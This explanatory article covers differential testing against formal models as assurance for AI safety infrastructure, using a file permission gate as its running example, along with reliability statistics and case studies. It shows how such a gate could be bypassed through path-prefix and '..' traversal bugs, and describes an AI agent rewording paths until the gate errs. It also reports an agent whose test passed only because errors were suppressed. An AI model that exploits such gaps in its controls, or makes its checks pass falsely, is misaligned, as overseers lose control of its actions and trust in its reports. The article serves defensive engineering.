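# Testing software against formal models as assurance for AI safety infrastructure

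## Checking a program against a formal model: the basic ideas

Engineers can check whether a program is correct by testing it, which means running it on some inputs and examining the results, or by proving mathematically that it behaves properly on every input. Testing takes little effort but leaves almost all possible inputs untried. Proof takes so much specialist work that few programs in everyday use have one. Differential testing against a formal model lies between the two. Engineers write a second, much simpler version of the program, run both versions on the same large set of inputs, and investigate every difference in the results.

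The implementation is the program that runs in production. A specification is a statement of what that program should do, and it is formal if its language has an exact mathematical meaning. A formal model is a formal specification of a system. It is usually much smaller and simpler than the implementation because it can leave out speed, error messages and anything else that doesn't affect the answer. A model is executable if it can compute the right answer for a given input.

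AI companies and their customers surround AI systems with software that limits or records what those systems do. This AI safety infrastructure includes permission gates, which allow or deny each action an AI agent requests; content filters, which block dangerous requests and answers; sandboxes, which confine the code an agent runs; logs of what happened; and monitors, which raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Most of it is ordinary software that matches rules, handles files and isolates processes. Some components, including many content filters, instead learn their behaviour from examples, and nobody can write down a short model of the right answer for them. The ordinary software can still be flawed. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, warn that developers are trying to contain AI systems trained to find security holes with the same flawed mechanisms inherited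 from earlier decades. A bug that normal users would hit once in a century matters more when the AI system being checked may be looking for it.

### A small permission gate

Suppose an AI agent works on a company's files, and a gate checks every request to read or write one against a list of rules. Each rule permits or forbids certain actions inside a certain folder. The gate allows a request if some permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, and denies it otherwise. Amazon's authorization language Cedar combines its rules in the same way, as Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar*. A model of the gate takes a few lines:

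```
matches(rule, request):
    request.action is in rule.actions
    and rule.folder is the beginning of request.path

decide(rules, request):
    permits = PERMIT rules that match the request
    forbids = FORBID rules that match the request
    if permits is not empty and forbids is empty: ALLOW
    otherwise: DENY
```

The model represents a path as a list of names. For example, `/project/keys/api.txt` is the list *project*, *keys*, *api.txt*. A rule's folder matches a request when the requested path's list starts with the folder's list.

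In one test, the first rule permits reading in `/project`, the second forbids reading in `/project/keys`, and the agent asks to read `/project/keys/api.txt`. Both rules match, so the right answer is DENY.

The production gate would be far longer. It would have to parse rule files, find the relevant rules quickly among thousands, handle malformed requests and report errors. Any of that code could accidentally change the answer.

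### What each kind of check establishes

In the test just given, a person worked out the answer DENY in advance. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed output is acceptable, and in ordinary testing a person makes that judgement case by case. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour, given an input, the "test oracle problem". People can do this for a few hundred cases, but Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point out that a program that reads one megabyte has more than 10^1,000,000 possible inputs, compared with some 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

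Property-based testing replaces the individual answers with a general statement, which a tool checks on many generated inputs. For the gate, the statement might be that adding a forbid rule never turns a denial into an approval. The tester doesn't have to write a model, and the tool can try thousands of rule sets. But a property usually specifies only part of the behaviour. For example, a gate that denied every request would satisfy this one.

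Differential testing against a model uses the model as the oracle. The tester compares the program's whole decision with the model's, so a gate that denies everything fails as soon as the generator produces a request that the rules allow. But the evidence still covers only the inputs that the generator produced.

A refinement proof removes that restriction by establishing that, for all inputs, the implementation does only what the specification allows. It cannot correct errors in the specification. If the person who wrote the gate's model forgot that forbid rules take priority, an implementation proved to match the model would have the same mistake.

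A proof also depends on things outside it. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, including the parts nobody has proved. For a proved gate, it would normally include the proof checker, the hardware, the code that loads the rules unless the proof covers it, and the compiler unless the proof extends to machine code. It would also include the arrangement that sends every file request through the gate. Security engineers call this condition complete mediation. Without it, an agent could reach the disk by another route even if the gate is correct. For the company using the agent, the gate itself is part of the trusted computing base, since the protection of the files depends on it.

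### One differential test, step by step

The procedure goes back to McKeeman (1998), who described it in *Differential Testing for Software* after using it for several years on C compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation. McKeeman compared compilers with one another rather than with a formal model, but the steps are the same. To apply them to the gate, suppose that its programmers compare paths as plain text for speed, so a rule applies if the path's text starts with the folder's text.

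A test starts with an input generator, the code that produces test inputs and so determines which cases can be tried. For the gate, it must produce a set of rules and a request. If it picks the folders and the path independently from all possible names, almost no rule will match, and the program and the model will both answer DENY in nearly every test. A better generator draws names from a small pool and builds the path by taking a rule's folder and changing or adding a name. The text-comparison bug can appear only if one name in the pool is the start of another, so the pool should contain names like *a*, *ab* and *b* rather than *project*, *keys* and *logs*.

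McKeeman's group met the same difficulty and distinguished seven levels of input. Random characters rarely got past the part of the compiler that splits text into words. Higher levels supplied grammatical programs, then programs with consistent types, and finally programs built around a realistic template. A generator can also produce many tests that check very little. Claessen and Hughes (2000), who introduced property-based testing for the programming language Haskell in *QuickCheck*, tested a function that inserts an item into a sorted list. Their tool discarded random lists that were not sorted, and since short lists are much more likely to be sorted by chance, only 19 of the 100 remaining tests used a list of more than one element. On a harder program that matches symbolic expressions against each other, every property passed, but for many properties over 95 per cent of the relevant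 tests were trivial.

Next the tester runs the model and the implementation on the same input, which has to include the inputs people forget, such as configuration files and command-line options. The first time McKeeman's group generated compiler options at random, one compiler could not compile its own header files. If the implementation crashes, the test has failed and there is nothing to compare.

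The two outputs then need a common form. The production gate may return a numerical code with an explanatory message where the model returns ALLOW or DENY, so a small piece of code translates the gate's output into one of those two words. McKeeman printed only a few significant digits of decimal numbers to keep harmless rounding differences out of the results. But the comparison can't check anything the translation discards. If both "forbidden by rule 12" and "could not read the rules" become DENY, then on requests the gate should deny anyway, the comparison won't reveal that the gate has stopped loading its rules properly.

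Comparing the gate's decisions with the model's is the easy part. In one generated case, a permit rule covers `/a` and the agent requests `/ab`, a different location. The gate allows the request because the text starts with `/a`. The model compares the paths as lists of names, finds no match and denies the request.

That failing case probably contains a dozen irrelevant rules and a path several folders deep. The tool shrinks it by deleting a rule or shortening the path, then running the program and the model again. It keeps the change only if they still disagree, and stops when no further change can be kept. One rule and one request remain, and a programmer can see the bug at a glance. McKeeman's tool had 23 such simplifications and typically cut test programs of 500 to 600 lines down to a few lines, which often took 10,000 or more compilations.

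Somebody still has to decide which side is wrong. In this case it is the gate, because a rule about one folder should not open another. But the oracle is often at fault. Most of the bugs that McKeeman's method exposed were in the comparison compilers. *Ghost in the Android Shell* (Memarian, Simner and colleagues, 2025) describes a specification for the hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart from the rest of an Android device. Random tests turned up nine errors in the specification. Project members also found five bugs in the hypervisor, four while reading the code closely enough to specify it and one by running the comparison. This suggests that a good share of the method's value comes from writing the model.

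When a formal model and a tool disagree, a third implementation can help to show which is wrong. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *K-ESBMC*, wrote an executable definition of ladder diagrams, a graphical language for programming industrial controllers, and used it to check a verification tool. The two agreed on 10 of 13 benchmark programs. For the other three, they ran the software that executes such diagrams on real controllers, and its results matched their definition each time. This software was not a wholly independent check, as they acknowledge, because they had already used it to correct the definition, whose first timers fired one cycle too early. Checking an oracle before relying on it is still sound practice, because with the early timers they would have blamed the tool for their own mistakes.

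### From comparing compilers to specifications for tests and proofs

The idea of random comparison predates McKeeman's name for it. In *An Effective Test Strategy*, a researcher at Xerox PARC recommended running a program on random sequences of operations and comparing its behaviour with that of a simulation. The researcher judged the resulting programs to be about as free of bugs as formal verification would have made them, but this was a personal impression, not based on measurement.

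QuickCheck, Claessen and Hughes's tool, made random testing easy to adopt, and by 2020 programmers had rewritten it for around 40 languages. Differential testing is a special case of what it does, since "the fast version and the simple version give the same answer" is itself a property. Claessen and Hughes suggested comparing a program with an older one, a slower but obviously correct one, or an executable specification. They used a simple program that decides whether a set of logical statements is contradictory to check a more complicated one, and found three bugs, all of them unstated assumptions about the input. In *Randomized Differential Testing as a Prelude to Formal Verification*, Groce, Holzmann and Joshi tested flight software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory by comparing it with a reference implementation on random inputs.

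When testing is meant to prepare for proof, it helps to use one specification for both. Dantas and colleagues used a framework that derives an interpreter and a prover from a single definition of a language. They ran the interpreter on every construct they modelled and used the prover to prove the simpler ones correct. They could not prove timers and counters correct, so the evidence for those is still testing. *Code-Specify-Test-Debug-Prove* (2026) presents a specification language for low-level systems code that supports checks while the program runs, property-based tests and machine-checked proof. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod recommend working in that order, from least effort to most. Tests that take little effort help remove errors from both the code and the specification, and a team attempts the proof afterwards if it wants more assurance. They trace the idea to the 1970s and think it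 "should have become routine practice long ago".

### When more than one output is acceptable

The gate has exactly one right answer for each request, and its model predicts that answer. Much other software can behave correctly in more than one way. *Engineering with Logic*, by Bishop, Fairbairn and colleagues, specifies TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic and email. Repeating a TCP test on the same machine can produce many different sequences of messages, because they depend on timers, scheduling and deliberately random choices. If the model predicted only one correct sequence, correct implementations could fail the check.

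The solution is to give the model the observed output along with the input and have it compute whether that output is allowed. A predicting model is a function *f*, and a test passes if *output = f(input)*. A judging model is a relation *R*, and a test passes if *R(input, output)* is true. Bishop and colleagues call a specification that can judge outputs this way "executable as a test oracle", and note that the two kinds of model are equivalent when the system is deterministic and the specification allows only one output for each input. Suppose the gate must also name a rule that justifies each denial caused by a forbid rule. If three forbid rules match, the model accepts DENY with any one of them, and rejects DENY with a permit rule or with a forbid rule that does not match.

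Judging a program's behaviour is much harder when the implementation makes choices that nobody can see at the time. A TCP implementation may pick a number internally that affects its messages only many steps later, so the checker has to keep several possibilities open and backtrack when one fails. Bishop and colleagues built a checker on top of a proof assistant to do this for several thousand recorded sequences. They advise designers of new systems to log such choices as they occur, which would make most of that machinery unnecessary. Memarian and colleagues used a simpler method for the Android hypervisor, where many calls may legitimately fail for lack of memory at moments that the specification does not try to predict. They pass the actual return code to the specification, which uses it to compute what state the hypervisor should be in. Their oracle is written in plain C, with no special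 mathematical language. With its supporting code, it is larger than the hypervisor itself, at around 14,000 lines against about 11,000.

Freedom in a specification can let useless implementations pass. Under the natural definition of conformance, the specification must allow every sequence of events the implementation can produce. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) points out that a program that does nothing meets this definition for any specification. The usual fix is to also require that the implementation stay idle only where the specification may. The hypervisor comparisons have a similar weakness, since an implementation that reported a lack of memory on every call where the specification permits it would pass them. Likewise, if a gate's model allowed a denial "when the system is overloaded", the gate could deny everything and never fail a test, unless the model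 also required some recorded sign of the overload, such as a timeout in the log.

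## What a run of passed tests shows, in probability

Suppose the example gate and its model have agreed on every request in a long series of random tests. A short argument then gives an upper limit on how often the gate can go wrong on future requests, provided that they resemble the tested ones.

### Carrying a property from the model to the implementation

Write *M(x)* for the model's output on an input *x*, and *P(x)* for the implementation's. Suppose someone has proved that the model has a certain property on every input. For the gate, the property might be that the answer is DENY whenever a forbid rule matches. Now take any request on which the gate breaks this rule. The model obeys the rule on the same request, so *P(x)* and *M(x)* must differ. Every violation is therefore also a disagreement, and for a random request:

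*Pr(P violates the property) ≤ Pr(P and M disagree)*

Disagreements can be more common than violations, because a gate that denies a request it should allow disagrees with the model without breaking the rule about forbids. The same tests also serve for every property of the model. If the team proves another property next year and the gate hasn't changed, the same limit applies to that property immediately.

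All this depends on the proof about the model being right, and proof checkers have bugs too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows the proof checker Lean accepting a bogus proof of that theorem because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. If the proof about the model is wrong, agreement shows only that the gate behaves like the model.

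### The bound after N tests

Call the probability of disagreement *q*. If the tester draws *N* requests independently, the chance that the gate and the model agree on all of them is *(1 − q)^N*. For a large *q* such a clean run would be a remarkable stroke of luck. The usual convention is to find the *q* at which a clean run has a chance of exactly 5 per cent:

*(1 − q)^N = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N*

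The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The shortcut is close even for 100 tests, giving 3 per cent when the exact figure is 2.95 per cent.

The tester can now say with 95 per cent confidence that *q* is below 3/N. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this means a program worse than the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all the tests. It doesn't mean that this program has a 95 per cent chance of being better than the limit. To claim that, the tester would also need a view of the program's reliability from before the tests.

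The Cedar team runs roughly 10^8 tests each night. If they all pass, the limit is 3 disagreements in 10^8 requests. That means at most one error in about 90 years for an agent that makes a thousand requests a day, but up to 30 errors every second for a service that answers 10^9 requests a second. Amazon reached 10^15 tests by comparing two authorization engines on production traffic. With that many tests, the limit for the same service is about one error every four days. These are the highest rates compatible with the evidence, and the true rate may be zero.

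The service handles 10^15 requests in just under twelve days, which is three times the permitted gap between errors. To limit a program to one expected error in a given period of use, the tester always needs a run without errors three times as long as that period. For one error a year at 10^9 requests a second, that is about 10^17 tests.

### What the bound takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the program does not change and that the tests are independent draws from the operational distribution, the mix of inputs that occurs in real use.

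Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit on how much worse the new one may be. Strictly, then, the count of passed tests starts again from zero with every new version. If a team runs 10^8 tests a night for a year on code that changes daily, each version has had only 10^8 tests, not 3.65 × 10^10.

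When test results are not independent, the number of tests can be irrelevant. Salako and Zhao use a model with two parameters, the probability *x* that the program fails on an input and the probability *λ* that one failure is followed by another. If *λ = x*, the tests are independent and a clean run of *n* tests has probability *(1 − x)^n*. If *λ = 1*, the program either fails every test or passes every test, and the probability of a clean run is *1 − x*, whatever *n* is. A program with a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.9999 of passing a billion tests.

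Salako and Zhao suggest that such correlation could arise if all the tests were unrepresentatively easy, or if the test oracle were wrong, so that nobody saw the failures. For example, a test program that mistakenly ran the model twice, instead of running the model and the gate, would always report perfect agreement. They also show that, on the most cautious reading, an assessor who gives such correlation even a 5 per cent chance should become more confident for a while and then less so, because after enough clean tests, faulty testing becomes a serious alternative explanation to a good program. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a few early failures can help, because they rule out perfect correlation. A comparison that has caught real bugs in the gate is therefore more believable than one that has never caught anything.

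### Inputs that random tests miss

Suppose a bug in the gate appears only when a 64-bit session number has one particular value. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 such numbers, so 10^8 uniform random draws have about a 5 in 10^12 chance of including it. A team that ran that many draws every night would take about 500 million years on average to find the bug.

The 3/N bound is still correct here, since uniformly random session numbers almost never trigger the bug. But real session numbers may not be uniform. If the bad value is zero, and client programs send zero by default, the bug could appear in production within a minute.

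The situation can be worse with paths. In most file systems the name `..` means "go back up one folder", so `/a/../b` is another way of writing `/b`. Suppose the model accounts for this and the gate does not. A rule permits reading in `/a`, and the agent asks to read `/a/../b`. The model resolves the path to `/b`, finds no matching rule and denies the request. The gate allows it because the path starts with `/a`, and the file system then opens `/b`, which no rule permits reading.

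The generator described earlier builds paths from the names *a*, *ab* and *b*. It is a good generator for finding the text-comparison bug, but it makes only tidy paths, so its chance of producing `/a/../b` is exactly zero. No number of tests will help. If the tester adds `..` to the pool, there are 64 possible paths of three names, and the gate wrongly allows three of them: `/a/../ab`, `/a/../b` and `/a/../..`. A uniform generator would then find the bug in about 20 tests. (If the model's authors had also forgotten about `..`, the two programs would share the mistake and agree.)

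So when a tester stops seeing new bugs, the program may still contain bugs that the test generator is unlikely to trigger. In the *FunFuzz* (2026) experiments, several fuzzers, which are tools that run a program on many generated inputs, each had 24 hours to crash the C compiler GCC. One fuzzer's count of distinct failures levelled off early, while another kept finding new failures to the end, including many that the other fuzzers never triggered.

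### When someone else chooses the inputs

An attacker has no reason to draw requests from the operational distribution. The inequality between violations and disagreements still holds, because it is true under every distribution. The 3/N bound no longer applies, because the tester sampled from a different distribution than the attacker's. For example, if a single session number opens the gate, a uniformly random request has about a 5 in 10^20 chance of causing a failure, but an attacker who has found that number by reading the code can cause one with probability 1.

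Software commonly contains faults that ordinary users hardly ever encounter. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

An AI agent can cause the same problem without being hostile. If the gate denies a request and the agent tries other ways of writing the path until one works, its requests will shift towards those the gate gets wrong. Each request also depends on the gate's earlier decisions, so the requests are no longer independent.

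Against such a source of requests, the tester needs to know whether any failing input exists. Some parts of a program are small enough to test on every possible input. The gate's final decision depends on only two facts, whether a permit rule matches and whether a forbid rule matches, so the tester can check all four combinations. A function of one 32-bit number has 4.3 billion inputs, which take 72 minutes to check at a million tests a second. For a 64-bit number, the same job would take 585,000 years. Paths can be any length, but the tester can set a limit. The pool *a*, *ab*, *b* and `..` gives only 340 paths of up to four names. Checking them all gives certainty about those 340, but would miss a bug that needs five names.

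Testers can also add boundary values by hand, such as zero, the largest possible number, an empty path, or a path one character too long. These would catch the bug at session number zero on the first attempt, but they don't help find a bug at an arbitrary number in the middle of the range.

Coverage guidance automates the search for rare cases. *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) describes how a greybox fuzzer such as AFL runs the program on an example input, changes the input slightly and runs it again. It keeps the changed inputs that reach new code and works from those. Suppose the gate compares the session number with the bad value one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Each correct byte takes the program to the next comparison, and a fuzzer that detects this progress needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts. If the gate compares all 64 bits at once, a partly correct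 number gets no further than a completely wrong one, so the fuzzer does no better than chance.

Coverage cannot reveal missing code either. A gate that treats `..` as an ordinary name has no special branch for it, so a fuzzer could run every line without ever trying `..`. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) also casts doubt on using coverage to decide when to stop fuzzing. Between the sixth and seventy-second hours of its fuzzing runs, code coverage stayed largely flat while the measures of bug discovery kept changing.

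### Splitting a proof and testing the pieces

The session number took 2,048 attempts instead of 1.8 × 10^19 because the fuzzer could work it out one byte at a time. In October 2025, Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, proposed a more general way to divide the work, called "fractional proof decomposition". With ordinary random testing, a bug ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests to find. With the new technique, according to Theorem's *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug*, the testing needed grows only with the logarithm of the bug's rarity. The technique combines property-based testing with partial evaluation, which uses what is already known about a program's input to work through part of the program in advance, leaving a simpler program.

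Suppose a failure requires *k* independent conditions, each with probability *p* on a random input. Finding it by testing the whole program takes about *1/p^k* attempts. Now suppose someone proves that the whole program is correct if each of *k* parts is correct, and that a fault in any part shows up with probability *p* when that part runs alone. The tester can then test the parts separately, in about *k/p* attempts, instead of proving each one correct. Making the bug rarer by adding another condition multiplies the first number by *1/p* but only adds *1/p* to the second, so for a fixed *p* the second grows in proportion to the logarithm of the first.

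Theorem demonstrated the technique on a real failure. To choose its next word, a language model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the software that runs the model then picks the *K* most probable ones. Anthropic used a fast approximate version of this top-K step on Google's TPU chips, accepting that it might make mistakes among the least likely candidates. As Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains, engineers removed an old workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed its cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that could make the step return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, losing even the most probable word. Benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the damage, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind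 Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who noticed that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug only printed its outputs, which means it had no oracle.

Theorem reports that it generated tests from a high-level specification of top-K sampling alone, without using the code that reproduces the failure, and that these tests would have caught the bug. Top-K is well suited to being split into parts that can be tested separately. A large model runs across tens of chips, so each chip can find the *K* largest of its own numbers and a last step can pick the *K* largest from those lists. Ignoring ties, this gives the correct result, because a number in the overall top *K* has fewer than *K* numbers above it anywhere, and therefore fewer than *K* above it on its own chip, so that chip's list must include it. The tester then only has to test the single-chip routine and the merging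 step, and can do so on short lists.

The demonstration is encouraging, but it concerns one bug, and Theorem already knew which operation was at fault. The bug also points to a weakness in testing parts separately. Anthropic found that the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and that the behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Testing a part separately assumes that it behaves the same way inside the full program, which may be false when the compiler causes the bug. The tests would then have to run the compiled production code in its normal surroundings.

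### How much reliability testing can establish

Life-critical equipment has the strictest reliability requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a control system that is allowed a 10^-9 probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. If it handles ten inputs a second, that is 2.78 × 10^-15 failures per input. Such a system would run for an average of 10^10 hours before failing, so a laboratory testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can establish such reliability by testing.

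They also rejected two shortcuts. One is to remove bugs, watch the failure rate fall and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that the team would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. The other is to run several separately written versions and combine their outputs by vote. This requires the versions to fail independently, which nobody can show for very rare failures.

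By the 3/N rule, Butler and Finelli's target needs a clean run of about 10^15 inputs, the number Amazon reached. The obstacle in 1993 was therefore the speed of testing compared with the speed of use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second in service needs more than a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a month needs 16 days. They set aside cases where testing is much faster than use, because real-time control systems rarely fit that description and because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A permission gate fits it much better, because testers can generate requests without flying an aircraft and the model supplies the right answer. A cluster that makes 10^8 comparisons a second would finish 10^15 in under four months, but the 3/N rule would apply only if the gate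 stayed unchanged for that long and the generator produced realistic requests.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion to Butler and Finelli by asking what an observer should believe after a program has run without failure. If the observer had no earlier opinion about the program, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failure, having already done so for *t₀*, is *t₀/(t₀ + t)*. So after a thousand hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another thousand. An observer who believes after those thousand hours that the program will typically run for a million hours before failing must have more or less believed it before the test.

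Such a belief could come from a good record with the same development method, but Littlewood and Strigini show how little confidence that record provides. After *n* successes in *n* projects, an observer who started out ignorant should give the next project a chance of success of *(n + 1)/(n + 2)*. Eight successes in eight projects give 90 per cent, and few organisations could show that eight of their past products met such a standard.

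The answer changes a great deal, though, if the assessor has good grounds for being 90 per cent sure that the program has no faults. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prediction consistent with a partly stated belief. The right-hand column below shows the formula's results when the assessor assumes nothing about the remaining 10 per cent.

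| Length of future use | Chance of no failure, no prior belief | Chance of no failure, 90% belief in a perfect program (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the clean run | 50% | 97% |
| 10 times as long | 9% | 93% |
| 100 times as long | 1% | 90.5% |

The last column never falls below 90 per cent, however long the program runs. Nearly all of that assurance comes from the assessor's initial belief, and the tests add a few percentage points for the near future. This is the strongest argument for combining testing with proof, because tests are only evidence that faults are rare, and a proof adds evidence that the program has no faults of a certain kind. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed.

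In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject and were more hopeful about some of this. They wrote that a new version of their earlier paper would probably put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim, and they saw definite advantages, in some situations, in recognising evidence that a program may be perfect. Faster computers, they noted, had made very long test runs practical, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle now mattered more. They complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, which an assessor would need to know to justify the 90 per cent. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit such as 1 failure in 10,000, since what testing can show depends on the system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise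 argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

Another approach uses information that the 3/N rule ignores. Böhme (2018) asked in *Assurance in Software Testing* what assurance a fuzzing campaign gives when it has found no bugs, and answered in *STADS* (2018) with a method from ecology. A biologist who keeps catching new species knows that many remain. If *s* species have turned up exactly once in *n* catches, the chance that the next catch is a new species is about *s/n*. For a fuzzer, the species can be the different paths that inputs take through the code. In one example, after 100 hours of fuzzing, the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 2 in 10^8. Böhme treats this as an upper limit on the chance of finding a new vulnerability, which is reasonable if a new vulnerability would show up as a new path. The gate's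 mistake with `..` might not, because the gate handles `/a/../b` with the same code as any other pathname.

The estimate also depends on who is doing the sampling. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, object that a fuzzer's figures describe the fuzzer's randomness, not how people use the software. They apply the same formula to user reports, treating defects as the species. The result, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3 per cent against a true figure of 27.7, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 per cent of the trials. If no defect has turned up exactly once, the formula gives zero. A tester whose gate and model have never disagreed would therefore get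 zero after ten tests or a billion, so the 3/N bound is still more useful for that tester.

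## Controlled comparisons: planted bugs, independent versions and weak specifications

After a clean run of tests, the 3/N bound limits how often a program and its model can disagree. It does not show what share of real bugs such a run would catch, or whether the model is right. To help answer both questions, a researcher can plant a bug and see which checks catch it, or have many people write the same program and see whether they make the same mistakes.

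### Proofs and random tests on the same code

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem on 123 open-source libraries that were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source software. Fuzzing a library requires a small test program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted these test programs into formal specifications, and Anthropic's language model Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB would cause a failure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proven property as the compiled program exiting normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed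 assertion.

While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These bugs are useful evidence about the limits of random testing because they were real and the fuzzers had already tested the same entry points.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. OpenNET reports roughly 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. People have to read the specifications but not the proofs, which Rocq checks.

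The guarantees hold inside a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not cover problems caused by concurrent threads, libraries linked at run time, or faulty hardware. Most servers and phones use other kinds of processor, and the proof does not cover a library compiled for one of those because it is a different binary.

The property is also modest. A permission gate that allowed every request would pass, because it would never crash. For zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude proved something much stronger, that the implementation follows the published standard for the format. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean many different things when they call software formally verified, and this project includes two of those meanings.

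Another part of the project is closer to differential testing against a model. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python, and used a tool called Verus to prove that it matches a formal account of the behaviour of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has no precise written definition, as Andrews and Zhang point out in *Formalizing CPython* (2026), so the formal account could be wrong. The team therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the rest, around 850 programs, were known edge cases.

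Once a proof shows that an interpreter matches its specification, randomly comparing the interpreter with CPython tests the specification. A new disagreement would most likely mean that the specification describes Python wrongly. Random comparison is useful even to a team that can produce a proof, because no proof can establish that a formal description matches a program that has no formal description.

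On its own, a run of 1.7 million random programs has an 84 per cent chance of missing an interpreter bug that affects one program in ten million. The proof, if correct, shows that the code meets its specification, so it would rule out such a bug unless the bug affected only behaviour that the specification leaves open.

Known edge cases can also hide bugs. If the tester sets the comparison to ignore 850 disagreements because they all involve, say, the formatting of very large numbers, a new bug in that formatting will look like another known disagreement.

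### Finding logic bugs without a model

A fuzzer without a formal model detects little besides crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers the bugs such a fuzzer misses, in which software keeps running but breaks unwritten rules about how it should work. The researchers tested four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

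*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two methods worked best. One is to have the language model read the source code and look for flaws. The other is to ask it for an informal proof that the program is correct, in the hope that the gaps in the proof will point to bugs. When the researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code is safe, it produced dozens of counterexamples. One is a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it, which Rust's compiler is supposed to prevent. The compiler bug that allowed this was more than seven years old. Claude also found over a hundred flaws in the part of the Linux kernel that decides whether small programs in a format called eBPF are safe to run inside the kernel. That component is a kind of permission gate, and engineers have examined it for years.

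Anyone can confirm a counterexample like the Rust one by compiling and running it. A review that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. After 10^8 clean comparisons, a tester can calculate an upper limit on the rate of disagreement, but there is no such calculation when a language model reads the code and finds no fault.

Language models can also supply the properties for property-based testing. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that reads a function's name, documentation and surrounding code, infers a property the function should always satisfy, and writes a test for it. For example, samples from the Wald distribution should always be positive, but the agent's test showed that the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative ones.

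The agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 popular Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56 per cent to be valid bugs, and 32 per cent to be both valid and worth reporting. Among the reports that a language model scored highest, 86 per cent were valid. In one false alarm, the agent found that a function for computing the date of Easter did not always return a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. Someone writing a formal model would have to settle such questions in advance, and could also get them wrong.

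In another case, the agent's property test passed on every input because the agent had wrapped the whole test in code that suppressed errors. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug.

### Independent versions that fail together

Comparing two versions of a program works best when they fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) measured how often that happens. Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine a specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately and produced 27 versions. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and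 checked the results against their own reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst gave the right result on more than 99 per cent of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

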